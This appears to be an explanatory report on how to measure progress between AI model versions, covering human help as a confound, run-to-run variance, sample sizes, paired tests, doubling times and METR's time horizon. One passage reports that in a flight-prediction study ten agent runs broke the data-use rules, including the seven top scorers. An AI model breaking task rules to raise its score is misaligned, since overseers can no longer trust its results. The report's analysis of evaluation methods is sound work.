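|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

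Jahani and colleagues attribute 51% of the total gain to the model, since the old prompts gained 0.0084 when they moved to DALL-E 3. The rest came from users adapting their prompts to the new model. This split depends on changing the model before the prompts. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020 on DALL-E 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and changing the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Neither percentage is the model's true share, because the new prompts helped almost exclusively on DALL-E 3.

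The study covers one pair of image models, and the total gain was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Each participant used one model for up to 25 minutes, so the results show how people adapt to the model they were given, but not what an operator carries over from months of work with the previous version.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that what operators learn from earlier runs of a task could affect later results. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, and Claude did more work per instruction for them. On coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers, so knowing the problem seems to matter more than being a programmer. Operators gain that kind of knowledge by repeating a task. However, the data are observational, and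 experts may bring tasks that suit the model better.

### Why the operator's impression is not enough

A randomised trial by METR gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much they helped. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with an average of five years' experience on the project. The developers described each task in advance, and the researchers then randomly assigned it, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When developers used AI, they mostly worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

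The effect is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one. The developers predicted an effect of −24% before starting and afterwards believed it had been −20%. The measured effect was +19%. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, their later estimate implies 80 minutes with it, while the measured effect implies 119.

The developers had recorded their own time on each task, and comparing those records across the two conditions contradicted their overall impression. This is a strong reason to keep records during the work. The trial measured how AI affected people's speed, so it applies only by analogy to how people affect an AI's work. But in both cases, the operator has the same difficulty of comparing what happened with a run that never took place.

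The 19% estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten developers from the original trial, the estimate was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For 47 new developers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. The 37-point change from +19% to −18% does not measure progress in the models alone, because the developers also had more practice with AI by then, had moved to tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and were choosing different tasks.

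METR considers the new data very weak evidence. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. It believes the raw figures probably understate how much AI was speeding these developers up by early 2026. One redesign it is considering is a simpler experiment in which everyone gets the same fixed task. A comparison of model versions could also be skewed if operators who are used to the newer model avoid giving hard tasks to the older one.

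Surveys still produce larger figures. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven people answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both were overstating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

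### Controls

The best control is a run in which the model gets no human input after the opening prompt. If no one intervenes in either model's run, there is no difference in intervention to correct for. These runs take little human time, and they are worth doing even when the tester mainly wants to know how well people work with each model, because they provide the baseline for measuring help.

Some tasks stall without a person, so the tester can write a script before the first run that lists what the operator may say and when. For example, the operator supplies the password if the model asks for it, sends the list of failures if the model stops while tests are still failing, and answers any other question with "use your own judgment". Even with the same script, a weaker model will stop more often and so receive more help. The tester should therefore report how many times each model triggered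 each line.

A log makes departures from the script visible. It should contain the exact text and time of every human message, what the model was doing just before each one, the operator's refusals, and any file the operator edited. A second person who doesn't know which model produced which run can then sort the messages into the six types.

If the same people have to test both models, they should not all start with the older one. Suppose that the later model is better by M points, and that an operator's second session with the task is L points better than the first because of what they have learned. The measured gain is then

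older model first: M + L

newer model first: M − L

If half the operators use the older model first and half use the newer one first, averaging their gains cancels out the effect of learning. For example, if the newer model adds 3 and learning adds 2, the first group reports a gain of 5 and the second a gain of 1, which average to 3. This works only if learning helps equally in both directions. Jahani and colleagues found that prompts written for the newer image model did not improve the older one's results, so the assumption can fail. Giving each operator only one of the two models avoids the problem but requires more people.

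Operators should also not know which model they are using. Someone who believes they have the new one may persist for longer or write more careful prompts. Harvard FAS reports that First Proof adopted this control in its second round, and that its researchers ran every query themselves, whereas AI companies had previously done the computing out of sight. The systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three mathematical harnesses from academic teams, and human referees judged the answers. Speed and writing style can reveal the model, so it helps to ask operators at the end which one they think they used. If most guess correctly, the blinding did not work.

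### Project Fetch

Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show what happens when the amount of human help changes along with the model. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first phase, in August 2025, when eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to make an off-the-shelf robot dog fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four. One team could use Claude models up to Claude Opus 4.1, the best then available to it. The other had the internet but no Claude.

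The teams began with the manufacturer's controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. The hardest stage, which neither team completed, was to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six.

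Connecting to the robot caused the most trouble. The team without Claude believed incorrect information online, discarded the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunch. The organisers eventually gave the team a hint. Later, the team left one member working on the lidar while the others moved on, and that person succeeded only near the end of the day.

In 2026 Anthropic repeated part of the experiment with almost no human involvement. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and compared its times with those of the two teams.

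| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Four | Four | One researcher, in a limited role |
| Model | None | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 at maximum effort |
| Runs | One | One | Three |
| Outside help | A hint about connecting | None mentioned | Laptop plugged in, commands and next tasks approved |
| Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
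| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On these four tasks, Opus 4.7 was 18.9 times as fast as the team with Claude and 37.7 times as fast as the team without it. Counting a fifth task, which only the team with Claude finished, that team took 264 minutes and Opus 4.7 took 12 minutes 7 seconds.

Neither ratio compares two model versions. The factor of 18.9 compares Opus 4.7 working almost alone with Opus 4.1 and four people, and the people may well have slowed things down. The team with Claude explored several approaches in parallel and wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects such as a controller that obeyed spoken-style commands. When its plot of the robot's position came out with the coordinates flipped, the team tried a different approach before returning to fix the error. Its steering program was better than the other team's and included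 live video, but took longer to build.

The like-for-like comparison is between the two models working without people. Before the first phase, Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 on the tasks this way, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. Going from that failure to finishing four tasks in under ten minutes is clear progress, but it can't be expressed as a ratio because Opus 4.1 has no finishing time. Ilie and colleagues also don't report how many attempts Opus 4.1 had or how long it was given. Because connecting came first, the failure doesn't show whether Opus 4.1 could have done the later tasks. A hint like the one that rescued the team without Claude would have shown how far it could get once connected.

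Several other things had changed by the second phase. Opus 4.7 skipped the stage with the physical controller, and Anthropic did not time a person using the model's steering program to retrieve the ball, although it confirmed that the program worked. The researcher's approvals probably gave the model little information, and waiting for them may have slowed it down. Plugging in the laptop could have mattered more, because there are several ways to connect to this robot, and a cable already in place might have settled a choice that had taken the human teams a good part of their day. The people who set up the second phase had also watched the first, so they knew which steps were difficult, and their account doesn't include the opening prompt.

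The three runs of Opus 4.7 took similar times on most tasks, but there was only one team in each human condition. Another team of four using Claude might have finished much sooner. Even if they had needed only a third of the time, about 60 minutes, Opus 4.7 would still have been about six times as fast. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Opus 4.7 was much faster than such a team, but not that it was 18.9 times as fast.

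Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but could not control the final push well enough to bring it back. People managed this with the handheld controller after some practice, and an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to do it autonomously. This task is not included in the speed ratios because there was no finishing time to compare. Anthropic also ran some preliminary tests with Claude Mythos Preview but left them out of the comparison, because the set-up and the way it served that model would have made the results not comparable.

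### Falling corrections at Anthropic

Records of everyday work cover far more cases than two small experiments with a robot. Anthropic found that its staff's Claude Code sessions averaged 5.4 human interventions in August 2025 and 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that the rate at which staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

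People may have intervened less because they had stopped checking. The rise in success makes that less likely, but the two measures overlap, because a session counts as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. An error that nobody noticed could therefore improve both figures. Claude also sorts the sessions by difficulty and decides which ones succeeded, so the success rate would be overstated if Claude were too generous to confident-looking work.

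The tasks changed as well. Anthropic warns that shifts in workload can make the success rates fluctuate in the short term, and slower shifts could distort a longer trend. The rates understate progress if staff hand over harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if staff learn which jobs Claude does well and how to describe them. Anthropic has some evidence that the model wasn't all that changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work among all Claude Code users grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code also contributed.

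In another test, Anthropic gave different models the same 129 moments from real research sessions, each taken when the researcher was about to go down an unproductive path. It showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5 gave the better suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. Because every model saw the same situations, changes in workload or learning by the staff can't explain the 13-point difference.

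The result is much weaker evidence about how models compare with people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge, again an Anthropic model, preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A team that logs its own sessions could use the same method with human judges to find out whether a new model needs less steering at the points where its predecessor needed it.

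### Dividing a gain between the model and the help

When a later result comes from a better model, more rounds and more human help, the only way to separate their effects is to test the different combinations. In this invented example, an earlier and a later model attempt the same task with one round or five, and with or without a person's help.

| Conditions | Earlier model | Later model | Gain from the model |
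|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no help | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Five rounds, no help | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| One round, with help | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Five rounds, with help | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

Someone who tried the earlier model once and then worked with the later one for an afternoon would see success rise by 70 points, from 10% to 80%. Under equal conditions, the later model is ahead by only 20 to 30 points. The rest of the gain comes from the extra rounds and the human help, which reinforce each other. For the earlier model, five rounds alone add 15 points and help alone adds 10, but together they add 40, because a person's diagnosis is more useful when the model has more rounds to act on it.

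With three changes there are six orders in which to make them, and each order divides the 70 points differently.

| Order of the changes | Model | Rounds | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, rounds, help | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Model, help, rounds | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Rounds, model, help | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Rounds, help, model | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Help, model, rounds | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Help, rounds, model | 30 | 30 | 10 |
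| Average | 25.8 | 25.8 | 18.3 |

Economists call the average over all orders the *Shapley value*. Here it gives the model and the rounds 25.8 points each and the help 18.3, which add up to 70 apart from rounding. It is a fair way to divide the credit when there is no reason to prefer one order, but it doesn't describe any actual change of conditions. A company that plans to run the later model unattended in a single round can expect the 20-point gain in the first row of the earlier table, while a team that already gives its model five rounds and plenty of help can expect 30 points.

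Testing all eight combinations takes many runs, because each success rate needs enough attempts to be reliable. A tester who has only the two headline results can learn most of what matters from two more sets of runs, one that gives the earlier model the five rounds and the help, and one that gives the later model neither. In the example, the success rates would be 50% and 30%. The later model would therefore add 30 points with the extra rounds and help (80% versus 50%) and 20 points without them (30% versus 10%). If the company has already retired the earlier model, the tester can still run the later model without the extra rounds or help, which is enough to show that the model alone accounts for 20 of the 70 points.

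## How many runs it takes to tell two versions apart

A model that is clearly better than another on average can still lose to it in a single run of each. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents the same task of improving a program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave late. They used three harnesses and ran each one 52 times with each of two models from the same family, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash and the larger GLM-5.3. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

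The larger model averaged 0.7471 and the smaller one 0.7380. That difference of 0.0091 is about seven times its standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate), so the larger model was almost certainly better at this task. But the scores of identical runs of the smaller model had a standard deviation of 0.0104, slightly more than the difference between the two averages. If one run of each model were picked at random, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time. Averaging three runs of each would cut that risk to about 14%, if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

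For planning, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a common approximation:

runs of each version = 16 × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the tester wants to detect. With s = 0.0104 and d = 0.0091, the formula gives 21 runs. That many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. Because the formula squares d, a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

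### Why identical runs differ

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. Some randomness remains even at temperature 0, because the servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide the work and which requests they process together. These differences can change which token the model chooses. In a long task, one changed token can lead to a different command, which returns a different result, and the model bases its next step on that result.

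In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in one harness. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 can therefore change the ability being tested without making the results repeatable.

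*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other sources of variation, including an agent's environment and the evaluation procedure. But an unchanged model can vary a great deal even on a single decision. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) twice gave a model the same 1,756 positions from Gomoku, the five-in-a-row board game. It chose a different move the second time in 46.7% of them.

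### What a handful of runs can establish

On a pass/fail task, the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate p after n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). After three successes in three runs it gives zero, as if the tester now knew the true rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that error bars of this kind are usually far too small with fewer than a few hundred data points. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating the average of many observations as normally distributed.)

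With only a few runs, it is better to work out which success rates could plausibly have produced the result. A model that succeeds 37% of the time will succeed in three out of three runs about 5% of the time, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Three successes in three runs therefore put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at about 37%. The same reasoning gives an upper bound when every run fails.

| Runs | If all succeed, the true rate is at least | If none succeeds, the true rate is at most |
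|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |

An earlier model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of one in four, so ten failures don't show that it can't do the task.

Comparing two versions is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. In AISI's simulated network attack, where Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, a newer checkpoint of the same model later finished 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but chance could easily produce such a gap. Nine of the 20 runs succeeded, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 62,120 of them, or 37%, the split between the versions is at least as uneven as three to six. This share is the *p-value* from Fisher's exact test, and it means that two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least this much 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint would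 have needed to finish nine runs to bring p below the customary 0.05.

This doesn't mean that the checkpoints are equally good. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −12 to +60 points, which leaves plenty of room for a large improvement. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten runs of each would detect the difference only about one time in eight. The number of runs needed for 80% power is roughly

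n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of the two versions.

| True success rates | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | About 350 |
| 30% and 50% | About 90 |
| 30% and 60% | About 40 |
| 30% and 80% | About 12 |

Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, so it needs somewhat more runs than this, nearer 50 to distinguish 30% from 60%. A tester who expects a large jump between versions can still confirm it with fairly few runs, but confirming a ten-point gain on a single task takes more runs than most people can manage.

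### Variation between tasks

Repeating one task measures the model's performance on that task more precisely, but not its performance on the next one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also scored their finished programs on flights from a later year. The larger model's advantage fell from 0.87 to 0.44 times the standard deviation between runs, a drop that extra runs scored only on the original flights would not have revealed.

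To support a claim about ability in general, a tester needs a sample of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at Anthropic, separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

variance of the average score = (V + W/K) / n

If a model runs each of n tasks K times, the variance of its mean score is V/n + W/(nK). V is the variance between tasks, which exists because some tasks are harder for the model than others, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Raising K shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

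In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, so V, the variance between tasks, is 1/12 and W, the average variance between runs of the same task, is 1/6. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Four runs of each task reduce it to 3.5 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 2.9. Using the same 400 runs on 400 different tasks would reduce it to 2.5.

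The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks the tester cares about. Few benchmarks come close, since people tend to choose tasks that are easy to set and score. The uncertainty about general ability is therefore larger than the standard error, by an amount nobody can calculate from the scores.

If the claim covers only the tasks in the set, V drops out and repeated runs are enough. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that, in the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a two-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 complete runs, and a one-point gain about 36. A single run of each version therefore gives very little evidence of a one-point improvement.

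### Comparing the versions task by task

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the tester should subtract their scores on each task before averaging. Much of the variation between tasks then cancels out, because a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other. The standard error of the average difference is

√(variance of the per-task differences / n)

Miller calls this a free reduction in variance, since it needs no extra runs. It reduces variance only to the extent that the same tasks are difficult for both models, which seems especially likely for successive versions from one company.

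For pass/fail results with one run per task, McNemar's test applies the same idea. It leaves out the tasks on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each remaining task is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Here are two invented results on 100 tasks, in both of which the earlier version passes 60 and the later one 70:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
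|---|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 56 | 45 |
| Only the later version passes | 14 | 25 |
| Only the earlier version passes | 4 | 15 |
| Neither passes | 26 | 15 |
| Standard error of the difference | 4.1 points | 6.2 points |
| p-value from McNemar's test | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The totals alone give a standard error of 6.7 points and a p-value of about 0.18 in both cases. The per-task results make the first improvement fairly convincing and leave the second in doubt, so testers should publish them along with the total. If testers run each task several times, they can average each version's results on each task and use the paired standard error instead of McNemar's test.

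Small improvements are hard to detect even with pairing. In one of Miller's examples, each version answers 198 questions once, and the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 13.2 points. Answering each question ten times lowers that to 7.5 points, and by the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6. Detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even if there is no variation between runs.

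These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but many test sets contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this idea to planning a test. Ten bugs from one software project measure a model's coding ability less precisely than ten bugs from ten projects.

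### Repeated tests

Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, tested models on 28 tasks that involve preparing or checking work for particle-physics software. They repeated the whole set five times for ten models on a local machine, with the same prompts and settings. The result changed between pass and fail at least once in 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task (17.5%). A model's total varied by up to three passes across the repeats. Five repeats did not always capture the full range. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B passed 10 or 11 tasks in every repeat, but only 9 in the separate run used for the main results. Singh and Vempati conclude that a lead of one or two passes is not enough to rank one model above another. They did not repeat the tests with models served by AI companies, whose results may vary more or less.

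A model can get the same total score in two runs while passing different tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models operate parts of web pages such as sliders, menus and date pickers. GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, scored 52.5% in both of two runs on 278 tasks. But 48 of the tasks (17.3%) had a different outcome the second time, with 24 going from fail to pass and 24 from pass to fail. If the second run had come from a later version, someone could easily have reported the 24 new passes as new abilities.

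The exact tie was partly luck. If each of the 48 changed tasks is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of √48, or about 7 tasks, which is 2.5 points. Guan and colleagues repeated eight combinations of model and interface, and the two totals for each differed by at most 1.4 points. This suggests that the large differences in their main results are not just noise, but two runs are too few to estimate the variation well.

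The top of a leaderboard often depends on smaller differences than these. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, with three attempts at each task. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed 58 of 63 attempts, and Claude Fable 5 passed 57. They add that Fable (from context, Fable 5.1) had completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs but "got unlucky in the official run". On 63 attempts, 95% would be about 60 passes, so the bad luck amounts to about two attempts, which is more than Fable 5.1's one-attempt lead over its predecessor.

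That lead also depends on a single security task, which Fable 5.1 solved and Fable 5 failed on all three attempts. If Fable 5.1 passed it all three times, then Fable 5 did better on the remaining tasks, passing 57 of 60 attempts compared with 55 for Fable 5.1.

Repeated attempts at one task also provide less information than attempts at different tasks. Three of Fable 5.1's five failures were on the same task. Treating all 63 attempts as independent gives its score a standard error of 3.4 points, but averaging the attempts at each task first gives 5 to 6 points.

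### When each run is expensive

Some tasks take days or cost thousands of dollars, so a tester may manage only three runs of each version. On a pass/fail task, that is too few to reach the 5% level with Fisher's test, because even the largest possible difference, three successes against none, gives a p-value of 0.10. With four runs of each version, four successes against none gives 0.03. With five runs of each, five successes against one gives just under 0.05.

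Three runs give more information when they are scored on a finer scale than pass or fail. Opus 4.7's three runs in Project Fetch took similar times, which is better evidence of its speed than three passes would be of its success rate. In Singh and Vempati's repeated runs, the number of passes had an average standard deviation of 3.4% of the tasks, while the graded score varied by only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. A graded score is worth using only if it measures something the tester cares about, since partly correct instructions may still be useless to a physicist.

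Before running the later version, the tester should run the earlier one several times and measure how much its results vary. Ban and colleagues used repeated Gomoku positions to set a baseline that any real change in behaviour had to exceed. It helps to do more than a few runs, because Jarmak points out that two sets of five runs from one unchanged algorithm can look as if they came from different algorithms. If the earlier version is too expensive to run repeatedly, a cheaper model can give a rough estimate of the variation.

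The order of the runs matters too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested their two models on consecutive days and could not entirely rule out a change on the servers in between. A smaller batch, in which the two models' runs overlapped in time, showed a similar gain. Alternating between the versions from the start spreads the effect of such changes over both. The tester should also fix the number of runs beforehand, because someone who stops as soon as the newer version takes the lead will often find an improvement that isn't there.

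With so few runs, one invalid result can decide the comparison. In the main part of the flight study, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Reading the highest-scoring run closely may therefore be a better use of time than starting another one.

If the question is about general ability and only a few runs are possible, the tester should spread them across different tasks. Suppose each version gets six runs. Six repeats of one task might show convincingly that the later version is better at that task, but six unrelated tasks, each run once with both versions, allow a broader conclusion. If the later version scores better on all six, the p-value is 2/2⁶, or about 0.03, which is the chance that one of two equally good versions would beat the other on every task. If it scores better on only five, the p-value is 0.22, and the tester should publish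 all twelve scores and say that the result is inconclusive.

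## From a difference between versions to a rate of progress

Once a tester has shown that the later version is better, the usual next step is to divide the gain by the time between the two models. For scores that grow by multiplication, such as speedups, people generally express the result as a doubling time:

doubling time = months between the models / log₂(later score / earlier score)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two scores is the number of times the earlier score has to double to reach the later one. In Anthropic's training-code test, where a model has to make a small training program run faster, the average speedup rose from 3× in May 2025 to 52× in April 2026. That is 4.1 doublings in 11 months, or one every 2.7 months.

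An error in a date can change the calculated rate of progress as much as an error in a score. When Anthropic first announced these results on social media, it dated the 3× score to May 2024, but it soon corrected the date (traeai, *Anthropic新模型Mythos Preview实现52倍AI代码加速,远超人类专家4倍上限*, 2026). With the wrong date, the two scores are 23 months apart and give a doubling time of 5.6 months, which makes progress look half as fast as it does with the correct date.

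### What two points cannot show

Results from two versions give only an average rate of progress. They are compatible with steady growth, a long plateau followed by a sudden jump, or fast early growth that is now levelling off. A tester needs results from at least three dates to detect acceleration.

Anthropic's correction added that the company had since run the test on a model from May 2024, which achieved no speedup. Going from 1× then to 3× a year later means a doubling every 7.6 months, which makes the next 11 months look like a dramatic acceleration. But 1× is the lowest possible score on this test, so any amount of progress in that first year could have gone unmeasured.

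The scores of the models in between suggest a slowdown instead. With dates taken to the month, doubling took 2.4 months between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, 2.9 months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 3.3 months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But estimates over such short intervals are sensitive to variation between runs. If another set of runs put Mythos Preview's average 20% lower, the last figure would be 6.9 months, and if they put it 20% higher, it would be 2.3 months. With the same changes, the estimate for the whole 11 months would stay between 2.5 and 2.9 months. A longer interval gives a steadier average but less information about the current rate.

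Neither kind of interval guarantees anything about the future. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus compares people who extend such curves to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects the doubling to continue until college.

### Why doubling the score is not doubling the ability

Even with the right dates, 2.7 months is the time a running speed takes to double, and speed can double without anyone becoming more capable. Since May 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a total speedup of 33×, in 82 steps. That is five doublings in roughly two years, but it doesn't mean the volunteers became 33 times as able.

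METR also gave six AI models the contest's code from March 2026, which people had already optimised heavily, and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours to gain each further 1%, most of it spent on ideas that fail, whereas an expert can make Anthropic's starting code four times as fast within a working day. Late improvements can therefore take much more skill than early ones.

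Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has this problem. Claims that progress is fast or accelerating require an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, but test scores may only rank the models. One of Lewis's examples is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all previous progress in AI, since the published horizon rose from 4.8 hours to about 12. On a scale of doublings, however, that step was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, to Opus 4.5.

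Lewis is right that nothing in the data makes doublings the natural unit of capability, but this doesn't affect narrower claims. The training code ran 17 times as fast after Mythos Preview's changes as after Opus 4's, and a doubling time describes that well enough as long as the writer names the quantity that doubled.

### How a threshold produces a jump

A pass mark can distort a rate even more than an awkward unit. AISI's simulated network attack, for example, has 32 steps. If a model had the same chance of completing each step of such a task, and its attempt ended at the first failure, its chance of finishing would be the per-step chance raised to the 32nd power.

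| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

If we count only finished attacks, there are almost none when the success rate per step is 90%, and then there seems to be a sudden breakthrough as that rate rises. The average number of steps completed rises much more evenly. How even the progress looks also depends on the unit, because the error rate per step falls to a fifth, from 10% to 2%. AISI's real results follow a similar pattern. Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps than Opus 4.6, but it finished three of its ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 finished none. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the calculation is only a rough model, but it is a good reason to check partial scores before calling a first success a leap.

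### Which dates and which models

Companies rarely publish the date a model finished training, but a tester can instead use the date it was released to customers or the date the company first used it internally. Either is reasonable if the tester uses the same kind of date for both models. Pairing Mythos Preview's first internal use with Opus 4's public release would shorten the calculated doubling time from 2.7 months to 2.2. The date of the test is the wrong one to use, because an old model can be tested long after it was built.

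The choice of models can matter just as much. The blog One Useful Thing counts eight doublings in METR's time horizon between GPT-4, at four minutes, and the spring of 2026, at 17 hours. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 37 months earlier, so the doubling time is 4.6 months. But Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, also managed tasks of about four minutes, according to Anthropic. Starting with that model shortens the doubling time to 3.1 months. Trend lines for the best available AI normally include only models that set a record when they appeared, which would favour GPT-4 as the starting point. A line through one company's models measures that company's progress instead, which may include catching up with its rivals.

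Adding more runs doesn't help if other things change along with the date. Biçici, Kaygusuz and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Platform Application Migration to HarmonyOS*, tested a system that converts phone apps to Huawei's operating system. Over twelve runs in the summer of 2026, its scores rose by 0.45 points a day, a rate that would take the best run's score from 81.8 to the maximum of 100 in about 40 days. But the runs covered six apps, the model changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 partway through, the last run used a GPT model, and the team kept improving its own software. Two runs of one app on consecutive days, both with Opus 5, scored 63.6 and 77.8, a gap as large as the trend would produce in about a month. The Wikipedia app scored lower with Opus 5 than it had with Opus 4.8 a week earlier. Biçici and colleagues rightly call the slope an association and don't claim that it measures improvement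 in their system.

### METR's time horizon

The main remedy for the limits of a single task is to use many tasks and put them on a common scale. METR chose human working time as the scale. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the method, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. The calculation has five steps:

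1. METR collects tasks of widely varying length, mostly in software.
2. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.
5. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

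The curve has the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b describes how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the result is one half. The method works because, as METR found, the time experts need is a strong predictor of whether a model will succeed.

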